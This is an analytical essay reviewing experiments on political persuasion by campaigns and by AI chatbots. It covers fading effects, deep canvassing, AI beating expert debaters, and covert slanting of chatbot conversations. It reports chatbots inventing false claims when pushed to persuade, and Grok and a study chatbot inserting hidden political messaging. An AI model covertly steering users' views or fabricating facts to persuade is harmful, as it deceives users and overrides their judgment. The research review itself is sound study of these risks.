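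The effects of campaigns often fade. Early television advertisements for Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, raised his support by about 5 points, but the gain disappeared within a week. In Ohio in 2016, Working America's late-summer visits raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by almost 6 points. That gain had disappeared by election day, and similar visits closer to the election had no effect.

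Fading also limits what repetition can do. Suppose that each week's messages raise support by e points, and that a fraction r of any gain survives to the next week. Then the total gain can never exceed

e / (1 − r)

If the messages gain 2 points a week and half of each gain survives from one week to the next, support can rise by at most 4 points, even if the campaign lasts for years. This model treats every week alike, but people may tire of a message or come to trust its source. Even so, a ruler who needed lasting support would benefit more from making the effects last than from making them a little larger.

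### Where campaigns do better

Campaigns can persuade people by telling them something they didn't know about an issue they already care about. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who shared its views. Many didn't realise that Gordon Smith, the state's Republican senator, was not consistently on their side. Letters correcting this mistake shifted their vote choice by about 4 points. This fits Mercier's argument that persuasion works mainly when it suits what people were already inclined to accept. This approach is hard to copy because most voters don't answer the surveys it requires.

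In North Carolina in 2016, Working America left leaflets attacking the Republican governor over a law on transgender people's use of bathrooms. Black voters seemed to react well to the leaflets and white voters badly. The organisation had not foreseen this, and removed many white voters from its lists after seeing the experiment's results. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) estimated that, in one state, targeting based on experiments won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polls and intuition. The evidence for these late gains comes from non-randomised comparisons, so it is less secure than the paper's main result.

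Campaigns can persuade voters more easily on ballot measures, because many voters have no settled view of an obscure tax or a sentencing rule, but they can still fail. *Pounding the Pavement* (Panagopoulos, Krasno and colleagues, 2026) found that canvassers sent to argue against campaign finance reform may have strengthened support for it.

Trusted sources can also have larger effects over several months. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 before the 2024 election and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive creators of online videos. To keep them watching, the researchers offered some participants $20 for each of nine quizzes they passed. After about three months, these participants' policy views were about 0.1 standard deviations to the left of those of people who had followed non-political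 creators, partly because the comparison group had moved to the right. Followers of the most political creators were also several percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris. The researchers detected no effect on turnout.

Creators who rarely discussed politics seemed more trustworthy to their followers, and probably had a larger effect per political video. So a source may be able to earn trust with recipes or jokes and later use it for political persuasion. According to one forum essay, an AI will probably do the same after years of giving good advice. However, participants who received only a recommendation watched much less than those who were quizzed and paid up to $180 for paying attention, and few governments could pay every citizen that much.

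### Deep canvassing

The most durable effects in this literature come from deep canvassing, in which a canvasser listens to someone without judging them and the two exchange personal stories. Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested whether it reduces prejudice against transgender people in the Miami area. They wrote to 68,378 registered voters, and 1,825 completed the first survey. Canvassers talked with the 501 of these who came to the door about transgender people or, in the control group, about recycling.

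The conversations about transgender people lasted around ten minutes. Canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, then suggested that this might help them understand what transgender people go through. These voters rated their feelings towards transgender people about 10 points warmer on a survey thermometer than the control group did, a larger difference than the 8.5-point warming in Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. The effect lasted for at least three months and appeared among both Democrats and Republicans. When the researchers later showed everyone an advertisement attacking a law that protected transgender people, support for the law fell among both the canvassed voters and the control group. That drop faded, but the difference between the two groups remained.

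This result needed repeating, partly because *Science* had retracted an earlier study of canvassing by the same Los Angeles organisation. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three more experiments, with 6,869 voters. The first tested attitudes towards immigrants without legal status. Arguments alone had no detectable effect, but the same conversations with listening and stories added changed attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. The other two experiments, on attitudes towards transgender people, produced effects of 0.08 and, by phone, 0.04. On a feeling thermometer with a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.08 would be only 2 points. The technique works, but the Miami experiment probably overstates its effect.

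Kalla and Broockman suggest that people resist persuasion partly to protect their self-image. Changing their minds means admitting a mistake, and it can feel like giving in to manipulation. It is less threatening when the listener doesn't condemn them. A story is also harder to rebut than a claim about immigration statistics.

INDY Week reports that deep canvassing also increased support for Biden in later experiments, so its use is not limited to reducing prejudice. *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that visiting people is costly and that many populations are out of reach. Automation could reduce the cost, but it would not necessarily reproduce the social situation, in which a volunteer with no power over the voter asks for an opinion and accepts the answer.

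### Persuasion in parallel

In the tests by Coppock and colleagues, Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to advertisements by similar small amounts. Coppock calls this tendency of opposed groups to move together in the same direction "persuasion in parallel", which is also the title of his 2022 book. If 70 percent of one party and 30 percent of the other support a policy, a good argument might raise these figures to 72 and 32, leaving the parties still 40 points apart.

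Aggarwal and colleagues' turnout results are compatible with this, even though the two groups moved in opposite directions. If the advertisements made everyone think slightly less of Trump, that could have brought a few Biden supporters to the polls and kept a few Trump supporters at home. The results of the North Carolina leaflet experiment are harder to reconcile with it, unless the difference between black and white voters was due to chance.

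Parallel movement means that someone trying to manufacture consent can shift opponents' views, but a message that moves them slightly leaves most of them opposed. Parallel movement is less useful for splitting an opposition, because a message that moves every faction two points in the same direction doesn't drive them apart.

### Close elections and unwanted rulers

Small effects can decide close elections. In an election with a million voters, a campaign that reaches a fifth of them and persuades 1 percent of those to switch to its candidate gains 2,000 votes, or 0.2 percent of the total. The opponent loses the same number, so the gap between the candidates changes by 4,000 votes, or 0.4 points. That would turn a loss by 49.9 to 50.1 percent into a win by the same margin. Some real elections are this close. Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about 0.24 points, for example. In *Political ads have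 little persuasive power* (2020), Coppock said that effects as small as those he had measured could settle a close race.

Making an unwanted ruler acceptable is a much larger task. Suppose 20 percent of the same million people accept a ruler installed by a foreign army, and the ruler wants half of them to. The ruler must gain 30 percentage points, which is 150 times the effect of the campaign in the example. Running 150 such campaigns would be enough only if their effects didn't fade and the last people were as easy to persuade as the first. Even acceptance by half might not be enough, since a small armed minority can keep an insurgency going. In Campaigns & Elections' *Do Campaigns Still Have the Power of Persuasion?*, Kalla told candidates to be wary of consultants who promise to close a large gap in the polls, and those gaps are usually smaller than 30 points.

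A new ruler may be less familiar than a presidential candidate, and the Philadelphia primary shows that a campaign can sometimes gain about 10 points when voters have no party label to rely on. But a foreign army is at least as clear a cue as a party label.

### Persuasion without competitors

None of these experiments changed the whole information environment. They left the candidates' policies and most of the news coverage unchanged. People in the control groups watched the same news as everyone else and talked to neighbours who had seen the advertisements. The experiments therefore measured the effect of adding or removing some messages in a place where rival parties and journalists are free to reply.

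Unlike a campaign, a government with a monopoly on information could decide which problems people hear about and keep the opposition's arguments from them for years. The American evidence gives some reason to expect larger effects under those conditions, since campaigns persuaded more people before competing messages arrived. But it cannot show how much larger the effects would be, or whether they would last when the official story contradicted people's daily lives. Evidence from countries where governments have controlled the media is more relevant to those questions, although preference falsification makes honest answers harder to obtain there.

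## Controlled experiments with AI persuaders

Human campaigners rarely move voters by more than a few points. Chatbots have done better in controlled experiments, and by 2026 they had beaten some of the most skilled human persuaders that researchers could recruit. Usually, the persuader had a text conversation of around ten minutes about a public policy with a stranger who had agreed to take part.

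### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They collected 76,977 responses from UK adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model instructed to change their minds, and then rated the statement again. They could stop after two rounds and still receive their full fee, but the average conversation lasted nine minutes.

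A persuasive effect of 10 points on this scale means that average opinion moved by a tenth of the scale's length, not that one person in ten changed sides.

OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written. For the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 52 percent.

Bigger models were also slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. At that rate, gaining another 30 points from size alone would take about 19 tenfold increases. Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from huge amounts of text, could matter more. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which were probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

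The researchers then tried post-training models specifically for persuasion. Training them to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations hardly helped. A reward model, a second AI trained to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind, worked better. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the effect of the open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, but only about 0.6 points to that of commercial models. A small version of Meta's Llama went from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The Llama result means that a government or a criminal group wouldn't need a leading company's best model to get a fairly persuasive chatbot.

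Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight instructions for the model, and the most persuasive was to concentrate on facts and evidence. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, 27 percent more than the 8.3 points from just telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Models told to imitate deep canvassing did worse than models just told to be persuasive, so a technique that works for human canvassers may not work for AI.

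Personalization added only 0.4 points on average, and never more than 1 point. This is some evidence against the idea that AI will persuade by finding each person's weak spot. But the models had little information to personalize with: at most a participant's first rating, a short explanation of it, and nine facts such as age and party. Even chatbots without this information could respond to what the participant wrote. An assistant that someone had used for years might gain more from personalization, but these experiments did not test one.

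The researchers used AI and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims, and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), Cornell University's account of the work, gives a possible reason from David Rand, one of the senior researchers. He suspects that a chatbot pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making up false ones.

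The researchers also estimated that using every method at once had an effect of 16 points on average and 26 among people who had disagreed at the start, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Those effects are very large by the standards of campaign research, and they came from a few minutes of typing.

### Voters in three countries

People are easier to persuade about a policy than about a presidential candidate, because party loyalty affects their answers less. Hause Lin, Rand and their colleagues tested persuasion about candidates in a study that *Nature* published the same month. About two months before the 2024 American election, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbot had each person's candidate preference and instructions to be polite and factual.

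The chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The chatbot for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him according to Waldron, or 2.3 according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. Rand told Scientific American that a shift of a couple of points was "not a huge effect" but was well above what he would expect from a campaign advertisement. About a third of the shift remained a month later.

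The effects were much larger in Canada and Poland. Chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points among 1,530 Canadians in the last week before the 2025 federal election, and by about the same among 2,118 Poles in the two weeks before that year's presidential election. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* quotes Rand's estimate that one in ten respondents in those countries reported a different voting intention afterwards, compared with one in 25 in the United States. Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that opinions shifted by roughly 10 to 14 points in a smaller American experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs.

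The American results fit the pattern from human campaigns, which also do better on ballot measures than in presidential races. The Canadian and Polish results fit it less well. Kalla and Broockman found that canvassers and leaflets had almost no effect in the last two months of an American general election, whereas the chatbots in Canada and Poland did well in the final days of the campaigns. Perhaps party loyalty is unusually strong in the United States, but three countries are too few to separate that explanation from other differences, such as how well voters knew the candidates. In Canada, for example, the Liberal candidate, Mark Carney, had led his party for less than two months.

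Facts seem to account for much of the persuasive effect here too. When the researchers stopped the chatbots from using facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 percent in Poland. The chatbots' factual claims were mostly accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those for their opponents.

Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Effects of this size therefore didn't depend on hiding the intent to persuade. A rational listener should discount facts that a known advocate has picked, but many of these participants evidently didn't discount them completely.

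### AI against expert persuaders

None of these results shows that AI persuades better than people do, because no human persuaders were tested in the same conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in four experiments with 6,923 participants in total. People chatted with either a human or an AI without being told which. The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

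The researchers tried hard to find people who could compete with the AI. They began with ordinary workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They then held a four-round tournament among 1,154 such workers and invited roughly the best tenth to face the AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. Finally, they hired canvassers from a British fundraising company, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

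The debaters chose the ten issues themselves, had three weeks' notice, and received £30 an hour for about eight hours of research. The canvassers earned £140 an hour. In each expert group, the most persuasive person won £1,000 and the next three won smaller prizes. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for every conversation. The bonus rose with their performance relative to the AI and averaged a little over £8.

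The AI won every comparison:

| Human persuaders | Number of people | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers found no sign of exceptional individuals who could match the AI. In the experiments with online workers and debaters, the most persuasive individual had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI. The AI was ahead on all ten issues. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group. Many of these people may have opposed it only mildly and needed only a small shift to cross the midpoint.

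Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching, which tested whether people could learn the AI's methods. In two four-hour sessions, they used a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it and read its instructions. They could also review their past conversations, see how far each one had moved the other person, and ask what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54 percent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could easily have been chance. A combined analysis of the debaters' two experiments put the AI's lead at 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

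### Speed and the number of claims

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of the AIs to the debaters' pace and shortened their messages to match. The AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95 percent range from −1.7 to 1.6.

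If superhuman persuasion means doing better than the best human persuaders under the same conditions, whether this result qualifies depends on whether writing speed counts as a condition or as part of the ability. The distinction doesn't matter to a campaign that wants votes, because it can use the AI at full speed. But nothing in the experiment suggests that the AI had discovered arguments or psychological tricks that a champion debater could not match sentence for sentence.

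The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect any difference between AI and humans. Participants' ratings fit this pattern, since slowing the AI lowered its scores about twice as much for strong arguments and for teaching people something as for being enjoyable or understanding.

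The researchers did not assign the number of claims at random, so its apparent effect might partly come from something else, such as how thoroughly a persuader answered objections. They also don't know why more claims persuade. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to someone. People may also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing each claim.

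False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied. This gives little support to Mercier's argument that people are good at spotting unreliable messages. But his account relies partly on people checking a message against what they already know, and few people know the figures on an obscure British policy. The AI's success also didn't depend on false claims, since some of the models were more accurate than the humans.

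If volume is the main source of the AI's advantage, reading speed limits that advantage. Six replies of about 300 words come to around 1,800 words, which take most adults seven or eight minutes to read, more than half of a 14-minute conversation. Additional claims also bring diminishing returns. Going from 12 claims to 37 was associated with a gain of about 4 points, and a similar gain would require tripling the number again, to more than 110, or a new claim every seven or eight seconds. A much more intelligent AI could choose better claims, but it could not make people read much faster.

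Speech would also narrow the gap in speed. An ordinary speaker says 54 words in about 20 seconds, and an AI on the telephone can't talk much faster and still be understood. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment, published in *PNAS*, in which about 4,300 American adults discussed either defence spending or aid to the poor with an AI caller. Whether the caller sounded like a man or a woman made no meaningful difference to its persuasiveness. People changed their views more on defence than on aid, and women tended to be more open to changing their minds than men. But the experiment had no human callers, so it can't show whether AI keeps its lead when both sides have to talk at the same speed.

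The text experiments may have overstated the AI's lead a little. To keep the humans from using AI, the researchers stopped them from typing until their partner had replied and disabled copying and pasting, which a real campaigner would use for prepared answers.

### Donations

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations to Save the Children, because participants give up nothing when they move a slider on a survey. They chose this charity to suit the human canvassers, whose company had raised more than £800,000 for it between 2016 and 2023. After talking to the AI or to one of 18 canvassers, each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it.

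Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a small donation would achieve, raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by nearly 7 pence. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher.

Other experiments have measured political acts. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two studies with 14,779 UK adults, in which AI models asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses or to give money to the organisation behind a cause. The models had sizable effects on behaviour, but success at changing attitudes didn't predict success at changing behaviour. Conversations full of facts, which work best on attitudes, were less effective at getting people to act. Rulers and armies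 usually need people to act, for example by paying a tax or putting down a rifle, and an AI that excels at winning arguments may need different skills for that.

The stakes were also tiny. The participants were giving a well-known children's charity a pound that they had received minutes earlier, and few people have a strong reason to refuse that.

### What remained months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants. In the three experiments on attitudes, 2,782 people rated their views again five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points, with a 95 percent range from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, so the AI was still 1.5 points ahead. The researchers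 detected no effect on a new decision about donating to Save the Children, made about four and a half months after the original one.

The lasting effect counts against the idea that participants merely told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since people are unlikely to keep that up for ten months. It also does not support the worry that opinions formed in response to a large number of claims are especially shallow, because the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and some participants did not return, but the AI's lead remained after corrections for dropout.

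Still, about 85 percent of the AI's effect had faded, so a persuader who wanted lasting support would have to keep talking to people. Most of the loss probably came early, because in the *Science* experiments only 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

No experiment has settled how large the effect of repeated conversations could become. Suppose that people have one conversation a month, that each adds 12.9 points, and that 40 percent of any gain survives to the next month. The total effect would then approach a limit of 21.5 points, given by e / (1 − r), where e is the gain from each conversation and r is the share that survives each month. The true limit could be lower, because people may tire of hearing the same case and the AI will have used its best arguments first. It could also be higher, because some of the effect seems to fade much more slowly than the rest.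 If only 40 percent survived each month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, but 1.9 points remained. These small lasting gains might add up over the years.

### Why other comparisons came out differently

Before these results, the evidence as a whole suggested that AI and humans persuade about equally well. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, or half a point on a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points. The 95 percent range ran from −0.05 to 0.09 standard deviations.

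That average conflicts less with the later results than it seems to. Hölbling and colleagues stopped their search in May 2025, and several of the studies they found had used GPT-3, which is very weak by later standards. In most of the comparisons, participants read a single message from an AI or a person and could not reply. When both write one short text, the AI loses its advantage of speed, so the results for the slowed-down AI would lead one to expect an effect near zero. The individual results also varied far more than chance would explain, so 0.02 is an average of quite different effects. In one analysis the AI did relatively better in conversations than with single messages, but twelve comparisons are too few for an analysis with that many variables.

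Results also depend on which form of human persuasion the AI is compared with. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, and found them equally persuasive. Less than a year later, much the same team found that newer models did better than advertisements. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 Americans. The first four models raised the share of people who supported lower tuition fees for illegal immigrants at state colleges by an average of 20 points, while an advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the models raised support by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement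 from the earlier study.

Those advertising effects are remarkably large. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's advertisements had moved voting intentions in a presidential race by 0.7 points, and here a single video moved opinion by about 20 times as much. Part of the reason must be the question, since few people have firm views on college fees for immigrants and nearly everyone had one on Trump. The measure was also generous, because it counted anyone who went from "neither agree nor disagree" to "somewhat agree" as a new supporter. The same conditions helped the chatbots, so comparing an AI's 20 points with the 0.7 from a different experiment would greatly exaggerate AI's advantage. Within this experiment, AI did about one and a half times as well as an advertisement on immigration. The chatbot also had more of people's time, with a typical conversation running to seven turns and more than 600 words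 from the AI.

Effects also varied by model. In the newer group, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest overall effect at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. The order was much the same on both issues.

Chen and colleagues also complicate the explanation that chatbots persuade through facts. They used the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* experiments and found no advantage overall. It helped Claude and Grok slightly but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. Another model then rated the conversations, and citing sources and numbers was unrelated to how far people moved. Urging people to act, for example by calling their representative, had the strongest positive relation, and arguing directly with them had a negative one. These ratings can't establish causes, because a chatbot may suggest a phone call only to someone it is already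 persuading. But they suggest that making many claims is one way for a model to persuade people, and that some models have other ways.

Studies disagree about whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments with GPT-4 and GPT-4o in which Lisa Argyle's team at Brigham Young University found interactive and personalized chats no more persuasive than one generic message. The *Science* experiments found a clear benefit from conversation and deserve more weight because they were much larger, though the benefit may depend on the model and the topic.

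AI tends to persuade best when the model is recent, can write at length, can reply to what people say, and argues about a policy on which they have no settled view. Without these conditions, its lead shrinks, in some cases to nothing.

### From volunteers to hostile populations

Every participant in these experiments had agreed to take part, nearly all of them for money. Rand points out, in Waldron's account, that a chatbot can persuade only people who engage with it, which he calls a high bar. If an occupying army offered its chatbot to a city, and one resident in twenty spent 14 minutes with it and moved by the full 12.9 points, average opinion in the city would rise by about 0.6 points. The residents who accepted would probably be those who minded the occupation least.

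The participants had no particular reason to distrust the writer, either. In the expert comparison, they didn't know whether their partner was a person or a machine, and the partner didn't represent an enemy. A villager who receives a message from the army that bombed the next valley knows who sent it, which matters much more than whether a person or a machine wrote it. In the *Nature* study, people changed their views even though they knew an AI was trying to persuade them, but researchers ran that AI, and it argued for one of the candidates on the ballot.

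One result might encourage an occupier. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started out further from its position, compared with 3.7 among those who started closer, so disagreement alone is clearly no barrier to persuasion. The researchers note that people who already agree have less room to move, which would explain some of this difference. Even the people who disagreed most were having a polite conversation about a British policy, and unlike many people under occupation, they had no friends to betray or losses to avenge.

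Giving away part of a £1 bonus is about as close as these experiments come to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI won that test comfortably. But a soldier who deserts risks being shot, and there is no obvious way to extrapolate from giving away part of £1 to risking one's life.

Each participant in the experiments also heard from only one persuader, with no rival to reply, and gave an answer the same day. In a war or an uprising, the other side has its own broadcasters, and perhaps its own AI that can also produce 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. A persuader who wanted to split an opposition would face people who talk to each other every day and have known each other for years. Hackenburg and colleagues say that AI's advantage over human strangers may not hold against persuaders the audience already knows and trusts.

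## AI persuasion in everyday use, elections and influence operations

Most people use chatbots for help with things like spreadsheets or recipes, and nobody pays them to discuss politics with one. A company or government that wanted to persuade them would have to make the chatbot bring up politics, preferably without their noticing. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, did this so obviously that users noticed, adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

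### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a much subtler version. They built a chatbot with web search and voice conversations, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled, 4,423 people in total.

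People spent the first four weeks getting used to the chatbot. The researchers paid them to use it to plan trips, check political claims and look up economic data. Those who already used another AI could provide a document describing their preferences. Average trust in the chatbot rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. A control group of 1,106 used the same chatbot without those instructions. The other 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about UBI. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

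Velez and colleagues chose UBI because it should be easy to change people's minds about it. Few Americans have firm views on it, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have supported similar ideas, so people can't rely much on party loyalty to form an opinion. It is also relevant to everyday conversations about jobs, money and automation. The chatbot could mention UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. A second AI model checked these remarks and removed closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

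The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to hear about UBI from the chatbot, but after five weeks only a third had. They then gave all three groups an economics news story and a list of suggested topics, which raised the share to 60 percent by the end. The chatbot brought up UBI in only about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95 percent range from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation, in which people could easily tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, moved attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much. On the more concrete question of whether the government should pay every adult $1,500 a month, the covert chatbot shifted support by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

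A weak chatbot can't explain the gap, because the two AI models behind it moved opinions on UBI by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a separate survey experiment. Low exposure explains part of it. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only the people who heard the argument because of them, the effect on those people was 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

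Much of the rest may be due to length and timing. A covert conversation contained a median of 54 words about UBI, compared with 212 in the open one. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas some people in the covert group had heard their last argument weeks before their measurement. Among those whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the final 24 hours, the estimated effect of hearing it was 0.14. But membership in this group depended on what people chose to talk about, so the figure is only suggestive.

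The remarks did not seem to have a cumulative effect. The third of the covert group with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but was no more persuaded. Seven weekly surveys found no detectable effect and no sign of one growing over time. This suggests that years of gentle hints might not win over a population, although one or two brief remarks are a weak test of that.

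Even these remarks made people in the covert group slightly more likely than the control group to call the chatbot biased and to feel that it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company in a competitive market has to worry about losing users this way. A government that allowed only one chatbot would not lose users to a rival, though people might stop believing what the chatbot told them.

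The researchers made persuasion easier than it would normally be by picking a favourable issue, paying people to keep chatting and adding prompts to create openings. Other features of the experiment made persuasion harder. The instructions were deliberately restrained, and the models were not trained specifically to persuade. Participants had used the chatbot for only a month and had consented to a study in which they might see persuasive material. The chatbot also didn't try to slant its choice of sources, although slanted sources could influence people without any explicit argument. The researchers dropped a planned follow-up survey because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

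### Campaign texts

A growing number of political campaigns used AI text messages to persuade voters in the 2026 US midterm elections, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. A human usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia who described himself as "personally pretty against AI", was among the candidates who used it.

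Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, sent AI messages to more than 1.1 million undecided voters. Only a little over 10,000 (about 0.9 percent) answered, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, but no one can tell whether the chatbot helped because there was no comparison group.

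Vector Political, a firm that sells the technology, gave a higher figure in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, putting replies at 5 to 10 percent. It also reported sending 2.5 million texts that year and having 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. Both can be true if each voter received between four and twelve texts.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites CBS News on a campaign in which 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. NPR gives the same 10 to 20 percent for Vector Political, but as the share of respondents who exchanged ten or more texts, which might take only a few minutes.

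### From a million texts to a few hundred changed views

These rates allow a rough estimate of what a persuasive chatbot could achieve by text. The example below assumes that a campaign texts a million people, that 1.7 percent reply and that 10 to 20 percent of those have a full conversation. It also assumes that a conversation has the same effect as in the experiments that compared AI with expert persuaders, which was 12.9 points at first and 1.9 points five to ten months later.

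| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People texted | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| People who reply | 17,000 | 17,000 |
| People who have a full conversation | 1,700 | 3,400 |
| Changed views at first | about 220 | about 440 |
| Changed views five to ten months later | about 32 | about 65 |

The numbers are only illustrative. The experiments measured movement on a 100-point scale, and the table crudely treats each point as 1 percent of people changing sides. The experiments also concerned British policies, and a chatbot arguing for an American candidate would probably do worse. People who reply to a campaign's text may be unusually easy to persuade, or they may mostly want to argue.

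Still, the quality of the conversation matters little when so few people have one, as the table shows. If all one million people had talked to the chatbot, it would have changed about 129,000 views at first, roughly 300 to 600 times as many. A perfect persuader that convinced everyone who stayed would change at most 3,400 views. A much better AI might write opening messages that more people answered, but it would still be one of many senders texting people who are tired of political messages. One Ohio voter told NPR that she received up to five a day.

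### What the midterm results can show

Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked outside experiments, its effects should have been visible in the midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that spending and lost badly. A late swing caused by AI should also have helped Republicans beat their polls, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

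The election results are weak evidence either way. Suppose a campaign texted all million voters in a district and won 440 votes from its opponent, the high estimate. Its margin would grow by 880 votes, or less than 0.1 percentage points. That is about 45 times smaller than a four-point polling error, so comparing the results with the polls can't reveal it. Polling errors of that size also have ordinary causes, such as one party's supporters being less willing to answer surveys. National polls overstated Joe Biden's lead by about four points in 2020, before campaigns had chatbots like these. And if AI had persuaded people weeks before the election, the polls would already have reflected the change.

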